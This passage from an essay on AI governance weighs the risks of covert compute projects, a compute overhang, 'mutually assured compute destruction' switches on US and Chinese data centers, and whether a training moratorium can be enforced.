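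A hidden project would have at most a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, according to a defense of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Its research would slow by a smaller factor. If tenfold more compute gives 2.5 times more research effort, as in the earlier calculation, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would still have about a quarter of the research effort. The plan's safety therefore depends on both keeping such a project small and finding it within a few years.

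The plan would also build up a compute overhang, which countries could immediately use for training if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could make the resulting race much faster and more dangerous than one without any agreement. Someone who already expects an AI catastrophe might consider this a small extra risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress gradual, the agreement could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

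The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If a deal between the United States and China broke down, both countries would lose the compute they had added since it began. Each might control a switch that could disable the other's new data centers. They could also build the new data centers in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. For example, American sites could be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

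This threat would make leaving the agreement less attractive, because neither country could keep its new chips for a race. But both would have to believe that the switches worked and that nobody could trigger them by accident or by hacking. Companies would also have to invest billions of dollars in data centers that a foreign government could disable. The threat would not apply to hidden chips, so a country with a large secret stock might gain if the agreement broke down.

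### Is a training moratorium unenforceable?

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, made an older objection that such checks cannot work. It argued that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower, so the government would have to rely on companies to report on themselves. Data and computing power are easy to get and have countless legal uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses.

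The claim about access is now largely wrong for frontier training. A developer needs tens of thousands of specialized chips to finish a large run in a reasonable time, and a handful of companies control production of those chips. Satellites can find most sites of that size. Inspectors could check the developer's records, but they would need legal access, even in the United States.

Brookings is still right about small experiments and right that the same chips have both allowed and forbidden uses. Its point about whistleblowers is also fair, since Scher considers them among the best ways to find covert projects. A government could therefore enforce a short moratorium on the largest training runs at home with tools that mostly exist. A moratorium between rivals would need inspectors on both sides and some tolerance for hidden chips, which could matter more the longer it lasted.
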